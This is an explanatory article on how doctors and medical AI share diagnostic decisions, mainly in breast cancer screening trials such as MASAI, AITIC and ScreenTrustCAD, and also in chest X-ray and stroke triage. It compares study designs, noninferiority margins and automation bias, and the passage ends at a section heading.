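# Dividing clinical decisions between doctors and AI: assistant, independent reader or triage

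## The ways a doctor and an AI can share a diagnosis

Medical AI systems take in a scan, a photograph or a written case history and return a judgement, such as an outline around a suspicious spot, a score for how likely cancer is, or a list of possible diagnoses. Radiology, the reading of X-rays and other scans, uses them most. As of early 2026 it accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, according to a July 2026 article in Knowable Magazine. On some tasks the software alone now matches or beats trained specialists. Hospitals have to decide whether the doctor should see the AI's answer and, if so, what the doctor should do with it.

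Researchers have mostly tested four arrangements. When AI is an assistant, the doctor sees its output, considers the case and makes the decision. When AI is an independent reader, it gives its own verdict, which counts as one reading alongside or before a human one. When AI is used for triage, it sorts cases before any doctor reads them. When AI is a later check, the doctor decides first and sees the AI's output only if it differs from that decision. The differences are easiest to see in breast screening, because researchers there have tried all four arrangements and the usual procedure already splits the decision between people.

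### One mammogram, four routes

In most organized European breast screening programs, two readers judge each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This is called double reading. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a further reader or a panel decides. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads alone. Practice also varies within countries. Of the five UK screening services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), four let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Two of the five sent every proposed recall to arbitration, and the other three sent only disagreements.

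When AI is the assistant, the radiologist sees its marks and a risk score on the screen with the woman's images. The radiologist, not the AI, makes the decision. The marks can be visible throughout or appear only after the radiologist has read the images unaided. In *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) recommended using all commercial breast-imaging AI this way for now, as an optional aid that a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report.

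When AI serves as an independent reader, it can replace one of the two radiologists. In the usual version, the remaining radiologist does not see the AI's output. If the two disagree, a human arbitrates, so the AI can prompt a further review but cannot recall the woman on its own. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that this was the most common set-up in the thirteen studies they reviewed. Another version has no arbitration and recalls the woman if either the AI or the radiologist flags her mammogram, so the AI's false alarms lead directly to recalls. The AI can also be added as a third reader alongside both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a test of this approach in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, and a high enough AI score sent a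 mammogram to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

In triage, the AI scores the images before anyone has opened them. In the gatekeeper form, women with low enough scores get a normal result that no human has checked, and people read the remaining scans as usual. A bolder form also automatically recalls women with the highest scores, so people read only the scans in between. In the mildest form, people read every scan, and the score determines whether one or two readers do so. The Swedish MASAI trial used this form and also showed radiologists the AI's marks on the riskier scans, so it tested triage and assistance together. In the US, FDA guidance puts triage software in a separate class from tools that mark or grade suspicious areas, on the ground that it reduces or eliminates some part of the care a clinician now gives.

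The clearest example of AI as a later check is the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). Two people read each mammogram and arbitrated as usual while the AI ran in the background. Staff saw its output only if the AI would have recalled a woman they had not, and they then looked again and decided. Used this way, the AI can lead to extra recalls but cannot cancel any.

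### Two meanings of "first reader"

The phrase "AI as first reader" causes real confusion, because researchers use it for two quite different things.

In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, by Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), "first reader" means that the AI supplies the reading counted as the first of two. In the Danish program they studied, the two readers work blind to each other, so the human second reader would not know what the AI had concluded.

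Calling the AI "first" can mean that it does the first of two readings, or that the doctor sees its view before forming one. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* uses the second sense, with the AI marking candidates in the images and the radiologist then making a diagnosis from them. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a customized GPT-4 with US physicians, has a better name for this, "AI-as-first-opinion", and contrasts it with a second opinion that the doctor consults only after answering. Some studies combine both senses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a radiologist did the first of two readings, and the second reader could see the marks. *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence* reviewed nine studies of radiologists working with AI, and in two of them it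 was unclear where in the sequence the AI came. Using "independent reader" for the first sense and "first opinion" for the second avoids this ambiguity.

### Counting hits and misses in 10,000 women

The comparison group in MASAI, which had ordinary double reading without AI, supplies realistic numbers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in that group and a specificity of 98.5%. The readers found about 5 cancers per 1,000, a figure in Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Scaled up to 10,000 women and rounded, that gives:

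| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| No cancer | 149 | 9,783 | 9,932 |
| Total | 199 | 9,801 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers flag, here 50 of 68, or 74%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear, here 9,783 of 9,932. The recall rate is the share of all screened women who are called back, here 199 of 10,000, or 2.0%. Three in four of the women called back do not have cancer. The 18 women in the top row who got a normal result but were diagnosed before their next screening round have interval cancers. These matter most to a screening program because they are cancers it was meant to catch but missed.

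Sensitivity depends heavily on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to surface. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round, and found that their AI had a sensitivity of 54%. When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, the same AI's sensitivity on the same mammograms was 91%. Recall rates depend on the score chosen as the threshold for recalling a woman. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a UK program where the vendor's recommended threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women, and local adjustment reduced that to 13.0%.

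Many of the trials set out to show noninferiority, meaning that the new arrangement is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. MASAI allowed a 20% relative increase in interval cancers, which would have raised the 18 in the table to about 21. A trial passes only if its whole confidence interval, not just its average result, rules out a difference worse than the margin.

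The margin is worth checking in any noninferiority study, because the word "noninferior" alone does not show how close the AI came to the limit. Kelly and colleagues used five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Five points of sensitivity is three or four of the 68 cancers, and five points of specificity is nearly 500 extra healthy women recalled, on top of 149. Their AI's specificity stayed well within the margin, at 94.3% against 95.2% for the first human reader.

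### What each kind of study can show

A randomized trial assigns women to one arrangement or the other by chance. The groups start out alike, so a difference larger than chance would explain comes from the arrangement, including its effects on the radiologists' habits and attention. Each woman's care also follows the decision her arrangement produced, which makes a randomized trial the cleanest way to compare interval cancers. But these trials have to be large, and MASAI randomized 105,934 women to compare just two ways of reading.

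A paired trial tests both arrangements on the same women, so it can detect small differences with fewer participants. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI each read the same 55,581 mammograms, and the researchers compared what different combinations of readers would have caught. But a flag from any reader sent the mammogram to the consensus meeting, so a cancer that one combination would have missed could still be found because another reader flagged it. The study therefore cannot show how many interval cancers each combination would have left.

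Researchers can also use paired data to simulate workflows. The GEMINI study modeled 17 workflows on one set of women, and all but one of the workflows were at least partly simulated. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes people would read the same way if their workload and reading partner changed. Nine of the thirteen studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review were simulations on past screening exams. Elhakim and colleagues also had to simulate the arbitrator's decisions for disagreements between the AI and the human reader that had never gone to arbitration. These simulations can't reveal automation bias, because no radiologist in them reacts to the AI.

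An observational rollout compares clinics or readers that adopted AI with those that did not, or the same clinic before and after. It shows real use at a scale no trial has matched, but it can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other differences. In the largest rollout that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed, covering 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists chose whether to use the AI, and those who did may have been more experienced or had different caseloads. Ciurescu and colleagues suspect that this kind of confounding inflates the gains in rollouts generally. Their caution is reasonable, but the one randomized trial in their review found a bigger gain in detection than the rollouts did, so the size of any inflation is unknown.

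In a reader study, clinicians judge the same set of past cases with and without AI, and the researchers already know the correct diagnoses. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises leaving at least four weeks between the two readings so that clinicians forget the cases. Reader studies are cheap and quick, and they let researchers deliberately include wrong AI advice, which nobody could do with real patients. Their weakness is an unrealistic case mix. Ordinary screening finds about 50 cancers per 10,000 mammograms, which is too many mammograms for a radiologist to read for an experiment, so researchers use sets with a much higher share of cancers.

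How often cancer appears among the cases changes how people read them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the sitting differed from the clinic in other ways, because everyone knew it was an experiment. Still, the pattern fits laboratory search tasks in which researchers varied how often a target appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one where people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when a hundredth did. False alarms can also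 be common in the laboratory. The five readers in *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases when free to recall as many as they chose, knowing that no patient would get a worrying letter.

The case mix also changes how often an AI's flags are correct. If an AI flags 80% of cancers and 5% of healthy women, 94% of its flags are correct in a reader study where half the cases are cancers. Among the 10,000 women in the table, it would flag about 54 with cancer and 497 without, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. It is sensible for a radiologist in the study to learn to go along with the flags, but the same habit in the clinic would send hundreds of healthy women for tests.

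### When a doctor improves on the AI

If the AI answers every case and a doctor then gives the final answer, simple bookkeeping shows whether the doctor helped. Call the AI's accuracy *a*. The loss rate *l* is the share of the AI's right answers that end up wrong after the doctor's decision. The correction rate *k* is the share of its wrong answers that end up right. Then:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*k*

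The first term is the AI's right answers that the doctor keeps, and the second is its wrong answers that the doctor corrects. The AI alone scores *a*, so the team beats it only if (1 − *a*)*k* is greater than *a* times *l*.

Suppose a doctor wrongly overrides 5% of the AI's correct diagnoses. If the AI is right in 75% of 1,000 cases, the doctor loses 37.5 of its 750 correct diagnoses, and must fix more than 15% of its 250 errors for the team to do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the doctor loses 45 of 900 correct diagnoses and must fix more than 45% of the 100 errors. At 95% accuracy, the doctor must fix more than 95% of the errors. Slightly above that accuracy, the team does worse than the AI alone even if the doctor fixes every error. The doctor's override rate is the same throughout, but a more accurate AI leaves more correct diagnoses to override and fewer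 errors to fix.

If the doctor always copies the AI, *l* and *k* are both zero and the team scores *a*. The same is true, by design, for every scan that a triage system clears without a human reading it. If the doctor ignores the AI, is right 80% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the AI's, *l* is 20% and *k* is 80%, so the team scores 80% however good the AI is.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for screening, because a program that recalled nobody would be right about 99.3% of the women in the table. The effect of adding a radiologist has to be calculated separately for women with cancer and women without. If the AI flags 80% of cancers and 5% of healthy women, and a radiologist reverses 5% of its right answers in each group, the radiologist must catch more than 20% of the cancers it missed to improve on its sensitivity, and dismiss more than 95% of its false flags to improve on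 its specificity. The same radiologist could therefore easily improve sensitivity while making specificity worse.

Automation bias means following an automated suggestion when it is wrong or failing to notice what it missed, which lowers *k*. Some radiologists call the second of these errors "automation complacency". Automation neglect means giving a correct suggestion less weight than its accuracy warrants, which raises *l*. Calibrated reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong, which keeps *l* low and *k* high. This is hard because a doctor who simply overrides more often tends to raise both.

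How often a doctor agrees with the AI is a partial clue to how many of its errors the doctor catches. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine, would speak to any colleague who accepted 99 out of 100 results from a tool known to be 95% accurate. On average, five of the 100 results are wrong, and the colleague overrode only one, so *k* is at most 20%. But a low *k* doesn't prove automation bias, since the doctor might have got the same cases wrong without any AI. Checking this requires the doctor's unaided answers to those cases.

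## AI sorts the scans before anyone reads them

Researchers have tested three versions of triage in large trials. In Sweden, an AI score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. In Spain, it determined whether anyone read the mammogram. In England, the AI only moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue.

### One reader or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Swedish trial MASAI, which ran at four screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to ordinary double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, Transpara 1.7, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images that scored 9 or lower, and two read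 those that scored 10. ScreenPoint had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of women would get each score, but only 7.2% got a 10.

The score set the number of readers, and radiologists could see it while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Radiologists were told to read the images before turning on the marks, and to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of those women, so they were willing to overrule the software.

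Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported on the first 80,033 women in 2023. Their breakdown of the AI group shows how well the score concentrated the cancers:

| Score | Women | Radiologists | AI marks | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 212 |
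| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist's time went to 7% of the women, who had 85% of the cancers that screening found. The results for the whole trial came in two later papers:

| | AI group | Double reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 | Hernström and colleagues |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | Hernström and colleagues |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Hernström and colleagues |
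| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | Hernström and colleagues |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Gommers and colleagues |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Gommers and colleagues |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | Gommers and colleagues |

Cancer detection was 29% higher in the AI group (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44.2% fewer readings. The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so it had only seven more false alarms.

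At the 2023 interim analysis, AI had already cut readings by 44.3%, but detection was only 20% higher, just short of statistical significance. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the AI and perhaps come to trust it more. They may be right, but a jump of this size could also be luck.

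A 44% cut in readings saves a smaller share of radiologists' total work, because they also do other work. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's time for the interim group, assuming 50 mammograms an hour. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* gives Norwegian figures in which reading screening mammograms takes about 9% of the working days available to the radiologists who do it. If that held elsewhere, MASAI's procedure would free about 4% of their time.

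### What the interval cancers establish

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the 20% margin, so the AI group met the criterion for non-inferiority.

The result means that a program like Sweden's could adopt this procedure and be fairly confident that interval cancers would not rise by more than 18%. It doesn't show that they would fall, because the data fit both a 35% drop and no change. Some coverage, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), still credited the AI with the 12% difference. Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against reading workload, and a program with plenty of radiologists might reasonably want a smaller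 one.

The rise in sensitivity, by contrast, was statistically significant, but sensitivity counts only diagnosed cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 11 fewer with AI. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, so that group had about 65 more diagnosed cancers overall, although randomization should have given both groups nearly the same number of women with cancer.

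Some of those 65 are probably cancers found early, and the matching women in the control group have cancers that nobody has found yet. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. It also raises the sensitivity figure as much as a useful find does.

Hernström and colleagues examined the types of cancer detected for signs of overdiagnosis. An obvious candidate is low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, a slow-growing cancer still confined to the milk ducts, and they found three cases in each group. Of the 21 extra ductal carcinomas in situ, 12 were high-grade and likely to become invasive. The researchers accepted that the other nine, which were intermediate-grade, might add to overdiagnosis. Most of the remaining extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

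This is only partly reassuring. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. A small, node-negative cancer may be harmless, or it may be a dangerous one caught in time. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took these features to suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", but the features can't distinguish between the two.

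Lång and colleagues had already pointed to a better test, which is to compare the number of cancers found at each group's next screens. A more sensitive method finds extra cancers the first time a program uses it because it picks up some that would otherwise have appeared in later rounds, so those rounds should find fewer. If the AI group's next screens find fewer cancers than the control group's, most of the 65 were cancers found early.

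There is no evidence yet on deaths. The closest evidence available is the kind of interval cancer each group had. Gommers and colleagues counted 38 interval cancers larger than two centimeters in the AI group and 48 in the control group, and 43 versus 59 of the types with a worse outlook. Both differences favor the AI group, but the researchers present them only as descriptive results.

### Sorting and marks came as a package

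MASAI tested triage and assistance together, so its results cannot separate the effects of the score, the change in the number of readers, the marks and the instruction to recall the top 1%. Separating them would have required at least one more group, such as one in which the software sorted the scans but the radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

Removing a second reader should, if anything, lower cancer detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. So the rise in detection very likely came from what the radiologists could see, which more than made up for the missing second reader.

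The radiologists could see the score as well as the marks. The researchers showed it deliberately, because how often people expect to find something affects how they search for it. A radiologist who knows that one in 14 scans in the pile has a cancer should miss fewer cancers, and one who knows that it is one in 5,000 should raise fewer false alarms. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias".

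Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not risen. That rules out radiologists recalling many healthy women because the AI marked their scans wrongly, but it would not show whether a radiologist had missed a cancer because the AI's score was low. The researchers also warned that reliance on the AI could grow if people came to see it as safe.

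### Low scores and no reader

In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists read 30,464 low-scoring scans and found six cancers. The Spanish trial, AITIC, tested leaving such scans unread. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The design and most of the figures below come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

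AITIC was a paired trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba that used the same software and version as MASAI. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Under the AI strategy, scans that the software scored from 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had the standard reading, so nobody's care depended only on the AI classing her scan as normal.

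The AI cleared 19,917 scans, which cut readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. Cancers found rose from 198 to 228, or from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls rose too, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. That is a relative increase of 14.8%, and the trial's margin was 5%, so the AI strategy failed noninferiority on recalls. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that it passed, which is a mistake.)

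The AI strategy led to about 222 more recalls and detected 30 more cancers. That is far more recalls per extra cancer than in MASAI, which had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers, but it is about the same as Córdoba's usual rate of one cancer in every seven or eight recalls. Local rules may be part of the reason. Córdoba's screening program has no arbitration, and either reader can recall a woman, according to the Córdoba group's earlier *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. MASAI's radiologists, who worked in Malmö, could take a doubtful case to a consensus meeting before recalling the woman.

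AITIC also combined sorting with AI support, but its paired design makes it possible to count the cancers missed through sorting. The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy missed 24 of them, 11 on scans that the AI had cleared and 13 on scans that radiologists had read with the AI's help. The standard strategy missed 54. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 with the 54, which makes the company's product look better than it should. The fair comparison is between 24 and 54, which still favors the AI strategy.

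The whole gain in cancers found came from the AI-supported reading of 11,384 scans, because nobody read the rest. Clearing the rest unread saved a great deal of work but missed 11 cancers. ScreenPoint Medical reports that only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 91% of these cases, so a single radiologist reading all the cleared scans would have found about six of the 11. Finding each one would have taken about 3,300 scans, or about 66 hours of reading at 50 scans an hour.

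The trial's results differed by type of scan. About 17,300 women had ordinary digital mammography, and the other 14,000 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays taken from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. With mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls barely changed. The number of readings fell by 62.1% for mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis.

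Nine of the 11 cancers on cleared scans were in the tomosynthesis group. That is about one for every 1,000 tomosynthesis scans cleared, against one for every 5,400 mammograms. The mammography rate is close to MASAI's one in 5,000. The numbers are very small, and some of the gap may arise because tomosynthesis lets radiologists see cancers that are invisible on a mammogram, which makes the AI strategy's misses more likely to be found. Even so, the case for automatic clearing is weaker with tomosynthesis, where the AI strategy missed more cancers and brought no clear gain in detection to offset them.

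AITIC's reduction in readings is consistent with earlier work. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes a 2021 simulation by the Córdoba group in which AI cleared over 70% of nearly 16,000 scans without lowering sensitivity. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed designs in which AI clears scans and found reductions of 19% to 70%. Researchers on Germany's PRAIM study have also simulated automatic clearing. But because AITIC used a paired design, the AI strategy's effect on interval cancers is unknown. The strategy also found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10.1% more invasive ones, so overdiagnosis is at least as much of a concern here.

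Both breast trials used a single product, in a version from 2021 or earlier. Lång and colleagues answered this objection for MASAI by arguing that differences between AI systems probably matter less than differences between radiologists. They also plan to keep the trial's mammograms to run newer software on them. Their argument is fair for MASAI, where a radiologist read every scan, but not for automatic clearing, where no radiologist can make up for a weaker product. ScreenPoint Medical itself notes that autonomous use has no FDA clearance and falls outside its European certificate, and AITIC's researchers called for more work on the law and safety of leaving scans unread.

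### Moving a scan up the queue

When AI only reorders the queue, a person still reads every scan. The LungIMPACT trial (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*) tested this on 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS hospital trusts in England. The trial randomized by day. On some days, a program called qXR flagged X-rays that looked abnormal so that staff could report them immediately, and on other days it sent no flags. Staff could see the AI's marks on all days, so the trial isolates the effect of sorting, which MASAI could not do.

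The flags cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34.1, but nothing after that improved. The median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days in both groups. Many of those CTs were unrelated to the X-ray, but among those done within 14 days the median was also the same in both groups, at eight days. The median time to lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the flags and 46 without, a difference chance could easily explain. Time to treatment and stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly.

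This is mostly because the report is only one of several waits before diagnosis, along with those for the CT and the clinic. A faster report can shorten the total wait by no more than the time it saves, which here was 13 hours out of 46 days, or just over 1%. Even that gain disappears if the next step has its own queue. In April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. If the next free slot is two weeks away, a report that arrives in the morning gets the same slot as one that arrives that night. The preferred option in English guidance is a CT on the same day as the X-ray, which happened 88 times with the flags and 84 times without.

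The same team had earlier got a very different result by changing what happened after the X-ray was taken. In the radioX trial, described in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported X-rays immediately, without AI prioritization, and could send patients straight to a same-day CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the trial included only 49 cancers. LungIMPACT's researchers argue that if they had also required immediate reporting, they would have been testing the new pathway rather than the AI.

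They call the lack of an effect conclusive, which is a little strong for time to diagnosis, because the confidence interval still allows for a reduction of up to 17%, or about a week. They tested only one product, but argue that this matters less for a trial of prioritization, since the AI flagged the great majority of the cancers and patients flagged by a somewhat more accurate program would have faced the same delays.

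LungIMPACT did not compare AI with no AI, so it is not evidence against using AI to help read chest X-rays. But it is relevant to how governments promote these tools. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* promised a rollout to all NHS trusts, and a lung cancer charity's chief executive welcomed it because faster results reduce anxiety. LungIMPACT supports the claim that AI speeds up results, but not the title's claim that it speeds up diagnosis.

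Stroke care is a better place for an alert. When a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries, specialists can thread a catheter up from the groin and pull the clot out, a procedure called thrombectomy. They can't begin until someone has recognized the blockage and called the team. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested software from Viz.ai that checks scans for these blockages and alerts the team by phone, on average within five minutes. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched it on one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. Staggering the start helped the researchers distinguish the software's effect from improvements the hospitals were making anyway.

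Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes, from a median of about 100. The time to injection of clot-dissolving drugs did not change significantly, which makes sense because doctors can give the drugs once a plain scan has ruled out bleeding, without waiting to learn which artery is blocked.

The alert came with group messaging and a way to view the scans on a phone, so the software's reading of the scan may account for only part of the improvement. It is also unclear how much patients benefited. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant difference in how many could live independently afterwards, but the confidence interval ran from less than half the odds to four times the odds. Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients to 13 of 103, but the comparison did not adjust for other differences, and eleven minutes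 seems far too little to explain a drop that large.

AI triage could also reduce delays in breast screening. Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* that many centers can't give women their results during the visit, so a woman with a suspicious scan has to come back. At an American safety-net service, which cares for patients with poor access to medicine, researchers used an AI model called Mirai to identify women at high risk and gave them a faster work-up. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* reports that this shortened the time to a final answer. As in radioX, patients moved faster because faster follow-up care was available.

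### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Even if reordering chest X-rays doesn't lead to earlier diagnosis, AI might still save labor by clearing the normal ones. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, found that AI cleared 42.3% of X-rays on average across the published studies, and 54.8% in one set of more than half a million. Average sensitivity was 97.8%.

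LungIMPACT gives a rough idea of how lung cancer diagnosis would change if AI cleared normal X-rays without a human report. Of the 558 people who were later diagnosed, the AI had called the X-ray normal in 55. The human report was also normal in 33 of those cases, so clearing would have made little difference to them. In the other 22, or 4% of the cancers, the human reader had reported something abnormal, and that report would never have been written. The opposite disagreement was more common, with 53 people in whom the AI flagged something and the human report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both were abnormal. An "abnormal" result could be any finding, including an enlarged heart, so the 22 and 53 are not counts of tumors that one side saw and the other missed.

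## AI as one of two independent readers

European screening programs already have every mammogram read twice, so the most direct way to save labor is to have an AI do one of the readings. The radiologist and the AI each read the mammogram without seeing the other's result. If the results differ, the case goes to arbitration by people who can usually see the AI's marks.

Keeping the readings separate protects the radiologist's from automation bias. She can't follow a wrong suggestion she hasn't seen, or skim a scan because the software marked nothing on it. Two readers who haven't influenced each other are also less likely to miss the same cancer. Still, a radiologist who knows that an AI will read the same scans might take a little less care over all of them. Panel members also have to resolve disagreements between the two readers, such as when the AI flags a scan that a colleague considered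 normal.

### The Stockholm trial

ScreenTrustCAD, the paired trial with two radiologists and an AI, tested this arrangement at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. The AI was Insight MMG, from the Korean company Lunit, and the two radiologists who discussed each flagged case could see its scores and outlines. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, reported what each combination of readers would have found among the 55,581 women:

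| First-stage readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. The trial's margin allowed for a 15% drop.

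Subtracting the rows gives 1,898 women whom only the AI flagged. The panel recalled 87 of them, and 19 had cancer. Only the second radiologist flagged another 1,030 women, of whom the panel recalled 160, and 8 had cancer. Replacing that radiologist with the AI therefore meant detecting 19 more cancers but missing 8, a net gain of 11. It also reduced recalls by 73, although it sent 868 more cases to discussion.

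AI alone found nearly as many cancers with about half the recalls, though "alone" describes only the first stage. Two radiologists still discussed every scan the AI flagged, and they knew whether their colleagues had flagged it too. If no human had read the scans first, the two radiologists would have had less information and might have recalled more women or missed more cancers.

The panels dismissed the AI's flags more often than a radiologist's. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues reported that panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by just one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI.

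The panels' dismissal of the AI's flags could reflect automation neglect. The 2023 paper suggests that panels were more inclined to dismiss the flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. In routine use only one colleague would have looked, so the trial may understate what the AI could add. The researchers also raised a more innocent explanation, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the AI may flag scans whose signs are less obvious to a radiologist.

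The 22% figure doesn't show whether the panels were too strict. They may have picked out the few convincing flags and left very little cancer among the rest, in which case they were right to be strict. That depends on how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later developed cancer, which the researchers planned to find out by following up interval cancers.

### Longer follow-up in the NHS

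The 39-month follow-up by Kelly and colleagues covered 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. Google's AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It picked out a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the cancers that screening found three years later. It would also have recalled more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

The AI did best on women attending for the first time. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and it flagged slightly more cancers. Radiologists normally compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones, but at a first visit there are none. This doesn't affect the AI because it never uses earlier scans.

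Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, rather than 50%, because two people still had to read the scans that the AI couldn't process. Arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time fell by 32% if each arbitration reading is counted as five ordinary ones. Cancer detection rose by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, when every proposed recall went to arbitration, and by 20.2% when only disagreements did.

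However, the simulation could count only the cancers that reached arbitration or the assessment clinic. It couldn't show what an arbitration panel would have decided about a cancer that only the AI had flagged.

### What panels did with the AI's flags

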